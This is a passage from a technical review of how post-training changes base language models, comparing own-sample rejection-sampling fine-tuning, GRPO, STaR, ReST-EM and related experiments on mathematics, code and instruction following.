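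The difference is only two problems, and the comparison favours the own-sample model because GPT-4o's answers weren't filtered with tests. Filtering added 3.6 points when the base model wrote the answers, so it might have put the model trained on GPT-4o's answers ahead. Still, using answers from a much stronger model gave no clear advantage here. Human-written training data did considerably worse. OctoPack, a filtered collection of real code changes with the programmers' descriptions, brought the same base model to only 50.6%.

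The most useful evidence comes from exchanging data between base models of about equal strength. CodeQwen1.5-7B reached 65.2% on its own data and 59.1% on data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. DeepSeek-Coder-33B reached 65.9% on its own data and 62.2% on CodeQwen's. Each model scored higher after training on its own data, so the difference can't be due to one model writing better answers.

After filtering, the distribution of a base model's own answers stays as close to the original as the filter allows, so fine-tuning on them requires less change than fine-tuning on another model's answers. Another model's answers also contain its habits of wording and layout, which the base model has to learn along with the solution.

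A strong enough teacher can outweigh this advantage. StarCoder2-3B rose from 27.4% to 35.4% when trained on its own data, slightly more than when trained on data from Llama-3-8B, but it reached 42.1% with data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The small model evidently learned things from the stronger model's data that it had not learned from its own filtered samples.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) found that instruction data close to a base model's distribution generally worked better, but that closeness alone wasn't enough. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on a stronger model's solutions, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Performance dropped sharply, and they concluded that training data also needs variety and quality, which repeated copying can lose.

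### Rejection sampling compared with GRPO

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared own-sample training with reinforcement learning, using the same base model, prompts and checker. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base. The problems came from a program that generates counting exercises, each with a single whole number as its answer. One starts with the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, then those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median. (Six numbers remain, and the lower of the middle two is 652.)

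Chaudhry used *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) to train the base model on its own solutions. The base model wrote 192 solutions to each problem, and a program kept those with the correct final number for training.

The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It works in small steps:

1. The current model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
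3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's *advantage*.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Chaudhry ran 300 such steps with eight problems in each, so GRPO trained on 19,200 solutions. Each step used solutions from the current model, while RFT used only solutions from the original base model.

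If one of the eight solutions to a hard problem is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct solution gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. On an easier problem with seven correct solutions, each correct one gets about +0.4 and the wrong one about −2.6. The advantages of the correct solutions add up to the same total for both problems, whereas in RFT the easier problem would supply seven times as many training examples. If all eight solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal for GRPO.

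Chaudhry used three sets of training problems. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model usually solved, and the mixed set had 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard. The curated set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The next table gives results on 300 new problems, except for the last column, which covers 100 of them. Ranges show the lowest and highest averages among the three training sets.

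| Model | Most likely token at each step | Average over random samples | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT | 65.9–69.6% | 51.2–54.4% | 94.0–96.3% |
| RFT, three rounds, curated set | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 74.3–78.8% | 70.1–77.1% | 95.7–96.7% |
| GRPO rewarding format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

The official assistant, Qwen3-4B, scored 74.7% on the first column's measure without its extended thinking mode. RFT's recovered share was therefore 31% with the mixed problems, −5% with the curated ones and −19% with the easy ones. GRPO's shares ranged from 95% to 155%. They can exceed 100% because GRPO trained the model on exactly this kind of problem, whereas Qwen3-4B is a general assistant.

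RFT also did poorly on a separate set of harder problems, which had more steps and larger numbers. The base model solved 25.0% of them, the official assistant 45.5%, and the RFT models between 25.5% and 28.5%, so RFT recovered at most 17% of the gap. The GRPO models often ran out of space on these problems, so Chaudhry draws no conclusions from their scores.

Poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the gap. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each set of problems and kept the best, but ran GRPO with a single published recipe. The two methods also used the same number of solutions on the easy and mixed problems. GRPO used more on the curated set, but it led there by 10.9 points, only slightly more than its leads of 8.4 and 9.2 points on the other two sets.

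### Why good coverage was not enough

GRPO did not increase the number of problems the model could solve with 64 attempts. Chaudhry concludes that it made the model reliable on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Li and Liu call this tail reweighting, a form of selection. True coverage may be a little below 98%, because the checker reads only the final number, and one of 64 guesses will sometimes match a small number by chance. But after GRPO training with the same checker, the model solved 78.8% of problems in a single attempt, so most of the correct solutions are very unlikely to have been lucky guesses.

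RFT also had access to correct solutions, since the base model solved 95 of the 100 training problems in the mixed set at least once. But hard problems made up 34% of the set and supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions that RFT kept, or 7.5%. RFT therefore trained mostly on problems that the base model could already do.

The results match that imbalance. On the hardest third of the test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. On the easiest third, every model scored at least 92%.

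RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one. Chaudhry had expected the curated set to close most of the gap, since it leaves out problems that the base model always or never solves. But each remaining problem still contributed solutions in proportion to how often the base model solved it. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of solutions per problem, but did not test this. A limit might help, because keeping one accepted solution per problem worked better than keeping them all in Lee and Liang's experiment.

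Fresh samples explain part of the difference. In the three-round version of RFT, each round after the first sampled from the newly trained model. The score with the curated set rose from 66.9% with one round to 70.1% with three. GRPO scored 77.8%, so the extra rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. This estimate is uncertain because the three-round model also trained for more steps and on more solutions, and running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

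The remaining 70% could come from any other difference between the methods. GRPO learns from wrong solutions as well as right ones, compares solutions within a group, uses a higher learning rate and refreshes its samples 300 times.

As a format-only control, Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for any complete solution that stated a final answer, correct or not. This raised average accuracy on random samples from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than RFT did with any set of problems. RFT's gain of 9 to 12 points could therefore come entirely from learning to finish and state an answer clearly. On a set of school mathematics problems, the format-only model scored 93.2%, compared with 88.0% for the base model, about 91% to 92% for RFT and about 93% for GRPO. Chaudhry ran this control only once, but it suggests that even GRPO may have improved little besides format on those problems.

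If training a base model on its own samples fails to bring out a behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it. With unlimited sampling, an experimenter could have collected the same number of correct solutions to every problem, but Chaudhry's RFT used whatever correct solutions the base model produced. Anyone reporting a failure should say how often the base model produced acceptable answers on the test prompts, and how evenly the training examples covered them.

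Mistakes in training or checking can also look like missing ability. Chaudhry's early RFT runs did not train the model on the token that ends an answer, and the share of validation answers that ran past the length limit rose to 36%. An early checker accepted only an exact answer line. It labelled 2,843 problems as hard, but the base model had correctly answered 678 of them in other formats. Chaudhry fixed both mistakes before the final runs.

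Other self-training methods have also ended below their starting point. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), some methods finished below the untuned model on a programming test and others on a science test. The paper's explanation is that the training set was too small for a model that was already strong. (Its "Base" means the model before this fine-tuning, which need not be a base model in the sense used here.)

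Chaudhry's results come from one synthetic task and one base model, with three training runs for each main combination. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. All the single-round RFT runs shared one set of base-model samples, so the variation among them understates the uncertainty. The experiment shows that this form of RFT did worse than GRPO, but a better form might have come much closer.

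### When filtered training keeps up with GRPO

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gap between the two approaches. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with RAFT, which repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. On average across three mathematics tests, the base model scored 23.6%, RAFT 52.3% and GRPO 56.3%, so RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain. RAFT++, a modified version, scored 56.1%, or 99% of the gain. RAFT++ corrects for changes in the model since it generated each batch of solutions, and limits the size of each update.

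The GRPO model is not the official assistant, so these percentages don't measure how much of the official assistant's improvement was recovered. They do show that learning only from correct solutions doesn't have to be a serious handicap.

Two differences could explain why this result differs from Chaudhry's. RAFT samples new solutions from the current model in every iteration, so only the first batch comes from the original base model. Xiong and colleagues also sampled four solutions to each of about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions to each of at most 100 problems. With only four solutions per problem, an easy problem can't add dozens of near-copies to the training set. Chaudhry accepts that the results are compatible, because the RFT experiment did not test sampling new solutions at every step.

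Xiong and colleagues also compared GRPO with Reinforce, a simpler reinforcement learning method that learns from right and wrong answers. They found that most of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring problems on which every solution was wrong. RFT ignores those problems automatically because they have no correct solutions to keep.

RAFT++, which trains only on successes, improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ model's solutions had become much less varied, so the filter had less to choose from. Xiong and colleagues conclude that learning from wrong solutions helps the model keep exploring.

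### Whether more data keeps helping

Raghavendra and colleagues found that post-training kept improving scores as they added data. Its benefits might be expected to level off quickly if it only brought out what a base model already has. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 15,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor. The largest models gained the most from extra data.

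In their programming experiments, the training data was a set of tasks and answers that StarCoder2, a base model, had written for itself, filtered by running the code. Llama and Mistral models kept improving as they were trained on more of this data. Steady improvement with more data therefore doesn't require text from a post-trained model or a person, but these results don't show that Llama or Mistral could have written the same answers.

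Scores rose much more slowly when CodeQwen1.5-7B was trained on its own outputs. Increasing the training set from 15,600 pairs to 74,000 raised its HumanEval+ score from 65.2% to 67.1%, a gain of three problems. The official assistant still scored more than ten points higher, and more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close that gap.

The objection is stronger for facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the Llama 3 base model's training data ended, such as an artist having the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model correctly answered 65% of direct questions about them. A version that had learned to answer questions in steps before this fine-tuning reached 81%. Training the base model on its own samples could not have supplied these facts unless it guessed them and the filter already had the correct answers.

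The experiment also tested whether the models could use a new fact. When the prompt included the relevant event, the plain base model correctly answered 34% of questions that required a further step, such as naming the artist's father. The version trained on step-by-step answers got 71%. That training used no information from after the cutoff, so the improvement came from handling facts better. The experiment did not measure how often the base model succeeded over many attempts, so it is harder to say whether the skill was new or had been there but unreliable.

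### Instruction following, refusal and longer tasks

*Self-Instruct* (2022) is the most direct test of general instruction following, beyond programming and mathematics. Dromedary later used its method to write prompts. The original GPT-3 wrote about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples of carrying them out. The researchers used simple rules to remove repetitive or badly formed text, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rest.

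On 119 language tasks that were not in the training set, GPT-3 scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. GPT-3 trained on its own samples scored 39.9, and an early version of InstructGPT scored 40.8. This training therefore recovered 97% of the gap in ROUGE-L score between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

GPT-3 scored so low partly because it didn't stop after answering, and ROUGE-L penalises extra text. T5-LM, a much smaller model with no post-training, scored 25.7 on the same tasks. If GPT-3 had matched that score, the share recovered would still be 94%.

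People also rated the answers to 252 new instructions, on topics such as emails, social media and programming. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the own-sample model was only 5% behind the early InstructGPT. Later versions of InstructGPT did better.

The weak filter makes these results more informative. One of the researchers checked 200 training examples and found that only 58% had a correct and acceptable output. Training on flawed answers still taught the model a good deal about responding to requests, as did training on failing programs in SelfCodeAlign.

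Adding more of GPT-3's own data helped very little beyond 16,000 instructions, but keeping the same instructions and replacing the outputs with ones from the most capable InstructGPT model improved the fine-tuned model by 10%. A stricter filter might have found better outputs among GPT-3's samples, but the researchers left that for future work.

Self-Instruct tested single requests. Since then, no one seems to have run a comparable test on longer conversations, comparing a base model trained on its own samples with an official assistant built on the same base.

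*ThinkSafe* (2026) is a closer test for refusal because it trains models on their own safe answers. Direct sampling can yield few acceptable refusals, so for harmful prompts, the researchers add an instruction to refuse. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, then filters out unsafe answers to both harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rest. This is very close to own-sample training, but the starting models had already been post-trained to reason, so their refusals may not come from pretraining. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adapts the same method to a narrower problem, teaching a model to refuse some requests within a topic while answering others.

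By contrast, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) starts from a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B, but its safe answers come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the official assistant version of that model. Training on filtered samples from Llama-3-8B itself instead would give the missing comparison, as long as the tests included harmless requests.

Among the experiments described here, Dromedary comes closest to testing honesty, but there was no official assistant on the same base model to compare its scores with. None of the experiments measures what share of post-training's gains is recovered on long tasks, such as repairing a large program over many steps. If the filter checks only finished repairs, there may be almost nothing to keep, as with a 20-step proof checked only at the end.

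## Repeating the cycle

When almost none of a base model's attempts at a task pass the filter, an experimenter can train the model on the few that do, or on easier tasks, and then sample again from the trained model. Researchers call this loop *expert iteration*. It can improve a model much more than one round can, but it changes what a success proves, because from the second round on, the training text comes from a trained model rather than the base model.

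### From board games to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow search program, the expert, looked ahead to find strong moves, and a neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate them. The network's quick guesses then guided the next search, which found better moves for the network to learn from. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes, AlphaZero used a similar search to train networks that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi.

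With a language model, sampling answers and checking them usually replaces the search. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced an early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in *STaR* (2022) and tested it on GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters.

1. The model answers a large set of questions. A few worked examples in the prompt lead it to write out its reasoning first.
2. The experimenter keeps the reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
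3. For each question the model got wrong, the experimenter adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for reasoning again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, it joins the training set without the hint.
4. The experimenter fine-tunes the original base model on everything kept.
5. The new model answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

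On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt. The loop raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the correct answers alone. On school mathematics, the loop raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them.

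The hint gives the model outside information about the answer to the question it is working on, so step 3 breaks the rule for own-sample training. On a five-option question, the hint carries only 2.3 bits, but it changes what the model writes. Starting from a known answer, the model may produce reasoning it would almost never have produced by itself. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) left hints out after preliminary experiments in which hints led to many solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Hints account for only 3.7 of the 35.9 points gained on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 of the 7.6 gained in mathematics, so the selection view can still explain most of the gains.

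Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied their version, ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 solutions to each of 2,342 programming problems. A program checked the solutions, and the team fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones, keeping at most ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set as they did in Chaudhry's experiment.

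The largest model gained 6.3 points on the mathematics test and the smaller one 5.9. To find out whether repetition was necessary, the team ran a single round with three times as many samples. The largest model then scored 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Repetition therefore helped, but a single round on the original model's samples produced most of the improvement.

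### What a second round changes

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step weights each answer by its reward. When rewards are pass-or-fail, this gives exactly the filtered distribution q. The second step fits the network to q.

If the network fit q perfectly, a second round would leave the distribution unchanged, because every answer would already pass the filter. Repetition helps because a real network fits q only roughly, and because it generalizes from the problems it solved to those it didn't. It then produces the first correct answers to some of those problems, which the experimenter can add to the training set.

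Both STaR and ReST-EM return to the original base model before each round of fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues found that this preserved performance on other tasks better than continuing from the previous round's model. The later rounds still aren't own-sample training, because the text comes from a model that has already been fine-tuned.

Suppose a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right one time in four, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task about once in a million (4^10) attempts, so 1,000 samples will almost certainly include no successes. But it will complete a two-step version once in 16 attempts, which is often enough to supply plenty of training examples.

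Suppose that training on these shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to one in two, in long tasks as well as short ones. The model then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the full task on each attempt, and a 62% chance of completing it at least once in 1,000 samples. The experimenter can next train the model on complete solutions. If that raises the success rate of each step to nine in ten, the model completes the full task on 35% of first attempts.

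This process counts as creation because it has moved the full behaviour into the accessible support, even though a filter selected every training example. It also needs far fewer samples. Collecting 1,000 complete solutions would take about a billion samples from the base model, but only about a million from the trained model, plus 16,000 to collect 1,000 two-step examples in the first round.

Success after several rounds still shows that no outside source had to write the solutions. But the experimenter has to sample the original base model on the final tasks to show that it could already do them.

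Zelikman and colleagues' experiments with addition resemble this example. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and longer ones almost never. Without hints, the model became good at sums of each length only after it had become good at sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5%. These scores are for single attempts, so we can't tell from them how many samples the original GPT-J would have needed to get a correct answer.

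*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports similar progress on arithmetic, mazes and string manipulation. Networks that trained repeatedly on their own answers learned to solve much harder problems than they had started with, sometimes improving exponentially. The filters used answer length and majority votes, so the harder problems needed no answer key.

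### The dispute over pass@k

Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle the most, since it draws new samples from the current model at every step. If repeated selection creates new abilities, they should appear there. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do not create any.

They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. In mathematics, they used true base models from the Llama and Qwen families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

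To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. In school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing inflated the base model's results more than the trained model's. The pattern was similar for code, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible, although the starting models in that experiment had already been post-trained.

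Yue and colleagues also report that the trained models' solutions have low perplexity under the base models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, and they conclude that these solutions were already in the base models' distributions. But perplexity is not very sensitive to the kind of change in the ten-step example, where the first round of training made a complete solution 1,024 times as likely. That is a difference of 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token for a 500-token solution, which changes the perplexity by about 1.4%.

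The comparison at large k is stronger evidence, and it fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that one reinforcement-trained model lost the ability to solve far more problems than it gained. Other results conflict with this. After ReST-EM, the largest PaLM 2 model beat its original version at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which trained models compare better when the metric also checks the reasoning, and others in which longer, carefully controlled training expands the set of solvable problems. *Primitives and Paths* cites work in which applying reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining improved their results at high k. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the same training mostly made existing answers more likely.

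These studies use different models, tasks and lengths of training, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Three experiments from 2026 address this by controlling what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins.

### Varying the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, chose an easily measured target, which was producing a specific film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and trained another to avoid it. They then trained the original models and both copies with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact words.

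| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Raised probability: before | Raised probability: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation started at 0% and stayed there. Model size can't explain the pattern, because the same Qwen3-8B network reached 100% or 0% depending on where it started. Pass-or-fail rewards only work if the model sometimes succeeds.

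The result changes when the reward gives partial credit. Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B more when its output needed fewer edits to match the quotation, and its success rate rose to nearly 50% instead of 10%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. Also rewarding each of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%, and some of the solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

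Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours with almost no support in the base model, and that this contradicts Yue and colleagues. The AIME result doesn't establish this, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so the solution was well within its accessible support. The version trained to avoid the correct answer is a better test, and its success rate stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. The partial credit also came from a known solution to the same problem, which gives the model much more outside information than a verdict on the final answer.

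The experiment shows that the outcome depends on more than the starting probability. With pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9% for the quotation, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% for the AIME problem. Checking intermediate steps closed this gap.

### Choosing a method and getting better at it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model had learned. Their problems used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with arbitrary codes in place of the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. The model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations in *evaluation* problems, and the starting number from the result in *inversion* problems.

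Forward reasoning works through the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems, while backward reasoning starts from the last operation, which suits inversion problems. The team fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems of two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or an even mix of both. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. The table shows accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

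| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The copies that had been trained on only one method never acquired the other. The backward-only copy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems, but stayed at about 12% on evaluation problems. Only the copy that had been trained on both methods became good at every type of problem. Training on short problems also made both single-method copies worse at long ones.

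Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the mixed copy's gain to choosing the right method for each problem, which it learned within about 40 training steps, and less to carrying out the methods more accurately. The single-method copies' results suggest that the two effects are hard to separate. Perfect choice without better execution would have given an accuracy of about 68%, and better execution with random choice about 54%. The mixed copy reached 95.7% because each improvement increased the benefit of the other.

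This is good evidence for selection among methods but weaker evidence about base models, because the starting model had already been post-trained and the team then taught it the methods directly.

### When a model has the parts but not the whole

The ten-step example assumed that practice on short tasks carries over to long ones. Experiments on combining skills have tested a version of that assumption, with conflicting results. *Primitives and Paths* and *Select and Improve* both discuss a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which models first learned two functions separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one function to the output of the other, and the skill transferred to new settings.

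Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained several arithmetic problems together, with each answer feeding into the next problem. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's results on chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not improve the results, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

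In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu of Oxford separately measured performance on individual operations and on combinations of them before training. The tasks used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu fine-tuned three small models on the separate operations until each performed them almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 examples of combined operations. Qu then trained all the versions with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only completely correct solutions.

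| Model | Combined examples | Within 64 attempts, before | First attempt, after | Within 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |

The two Qwen models mastered both operations but never combined them without examples. Gemma did learn to combine them, although it had solved none of the 150 test problems within 64 attempts. The test results gave no reason to expect this success, but Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

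If it solved each of them only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, so the 9,600 samples drawn for the test would usually include no correct solution.

Whether Gemma's new ability counts as selection or creation therefore depends on how many samples are drawn per problem. With 64 samples, the combined behaviour was out of reach before training and common afterwards. With 21,000, it was already present before training, though rare. The two Qwen models trained on 100 combined examples also solved many more problems within 64 attempts after training. Yue and colleagues found the opposite, but their models already solved most problems within a few hundred attempts, so there was less room for that number to rise.

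Qu's measure of the separate operations was not always reliable. Some versions learned one operation only from combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Testing only the separate operations would have missed this skill.

Whether the model ever produced a complete solution during training may explain why the earlier studies conflict, though neither Qu nor Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this on large models. This explanation would also fit the results of *OMEGA* (2025), in which models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that combined two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that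 training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Repeated own-sample training should therefore include some prompts that require the whole behaviour and are short enough for the model to succeed occasionally.

### What repetition costs

Each round depends on the variety of the samples from the round before. Yue and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning continued, accuracy on the first attempt rose while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. But the loss can be small, and across the five models that Cai and colleagues tested, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by only 0.5 points on average. Chaudhry's three rounds of rejection sampling lowered the share solved within 64 attempts by 1.3 points, and ReST-EM caused no measurable loss. ReST-EM ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the original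 model each time and limited the number of solutions per problem, all of which may help preserve variety.

Repetition can also strengthen mistakes that the filter misses. Suppose a model reasons carefully on half of its attempts at hard five-option questions and guesses on the rest. Careful reasoning gets 10% right because the model makes slips, while guessing gets 20% right. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts twice as many guesses as carefully reasoned answers. If training makes the model guess at the rate found in its training examples, guessing rises from 50% to 67% after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three. On easier questions, where careful reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, the same process would gradually eliminate guessing.

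When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to get more correct answers, more of the solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the written steps became meaningless and the model stopped improving. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* describes an "error avalanche", in which wrong answers enter the training set and make the next model less accurate, so it produces more wrong answers. Filtering by length and majority vote reduced the problem.

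Clay and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, which carry no information about quality. Its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%. Its output became slightly more predictable, so an increase in predictability does not prove that a model is improving. The same training raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probably because its most common answers were already good.

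A model's confidence may become less reliable even when its accuracy improves. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's focus on correct answers often makes a model's stated or implied confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. The filter discards failed reasoning, so the training set contains few examples of justified doubt.

Finally, the gains shrink over successive rounds. In ReST-EM, scores on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the improvement on new problems came from the first round. The programming model got worse in the second round, and Singh and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted the smaller set of problems. Problems that the model never solves also add nothing to the training data. After STaR ran for 36 rounds on school mathematics without hints, its final training set covered only 25% of the questions.

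Cai and colleagues tried to get past this limit with a little outside help. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to see what the current model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, at least three of which had already been post-trained. The choice of problems may explain part of the gain, but some of it probably came from the stronger model's solutions, which would be excluded if a model were trained only on its own samples.

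## Traits the filter did not choose

The filter determines which answers a model trains on, but not everything the model learns from them. After own-sample training, a model may show behaviour that nobody selected, or keep a habit even though the filter removed every example of it. So an experimenter who finds a trait in the trained model can't assume it came from the answers the filter kept.

### Instruction following from poems

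In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a base model starts to follow instructions. They fine-tuned base models on the answers in the LIMA data, without the instructions. They also trained models on narrow sets of examples, such as 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem with that title. An AI judge compared each model's answers to general requests with answers from the same base model trained on the complete LIMA data. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

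| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained only on poems or programs could write a biography or a recipe on request, but some traces of the training remained. For example, the model trained on mathematics tended to end unrelated answers with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions it was trained on did.

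The result for answers without instructions suggests that a base model already connects a request with suitable answers. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to the right answer with the probability it assigned to an answer meant for a different instruction. The base Llama 2 assigned the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time.

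The base model has only a weak tendency to write answers at all. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1% to suitable answers, 0.01% to answers that suit other questions, and the rest to text that isn't an answer. If training makes every kind of answer 10,000 times as likely relative to other text, the probability of a suitable answer rises to 83%, even though the training did not favour suitable answers over unsuitable ones.

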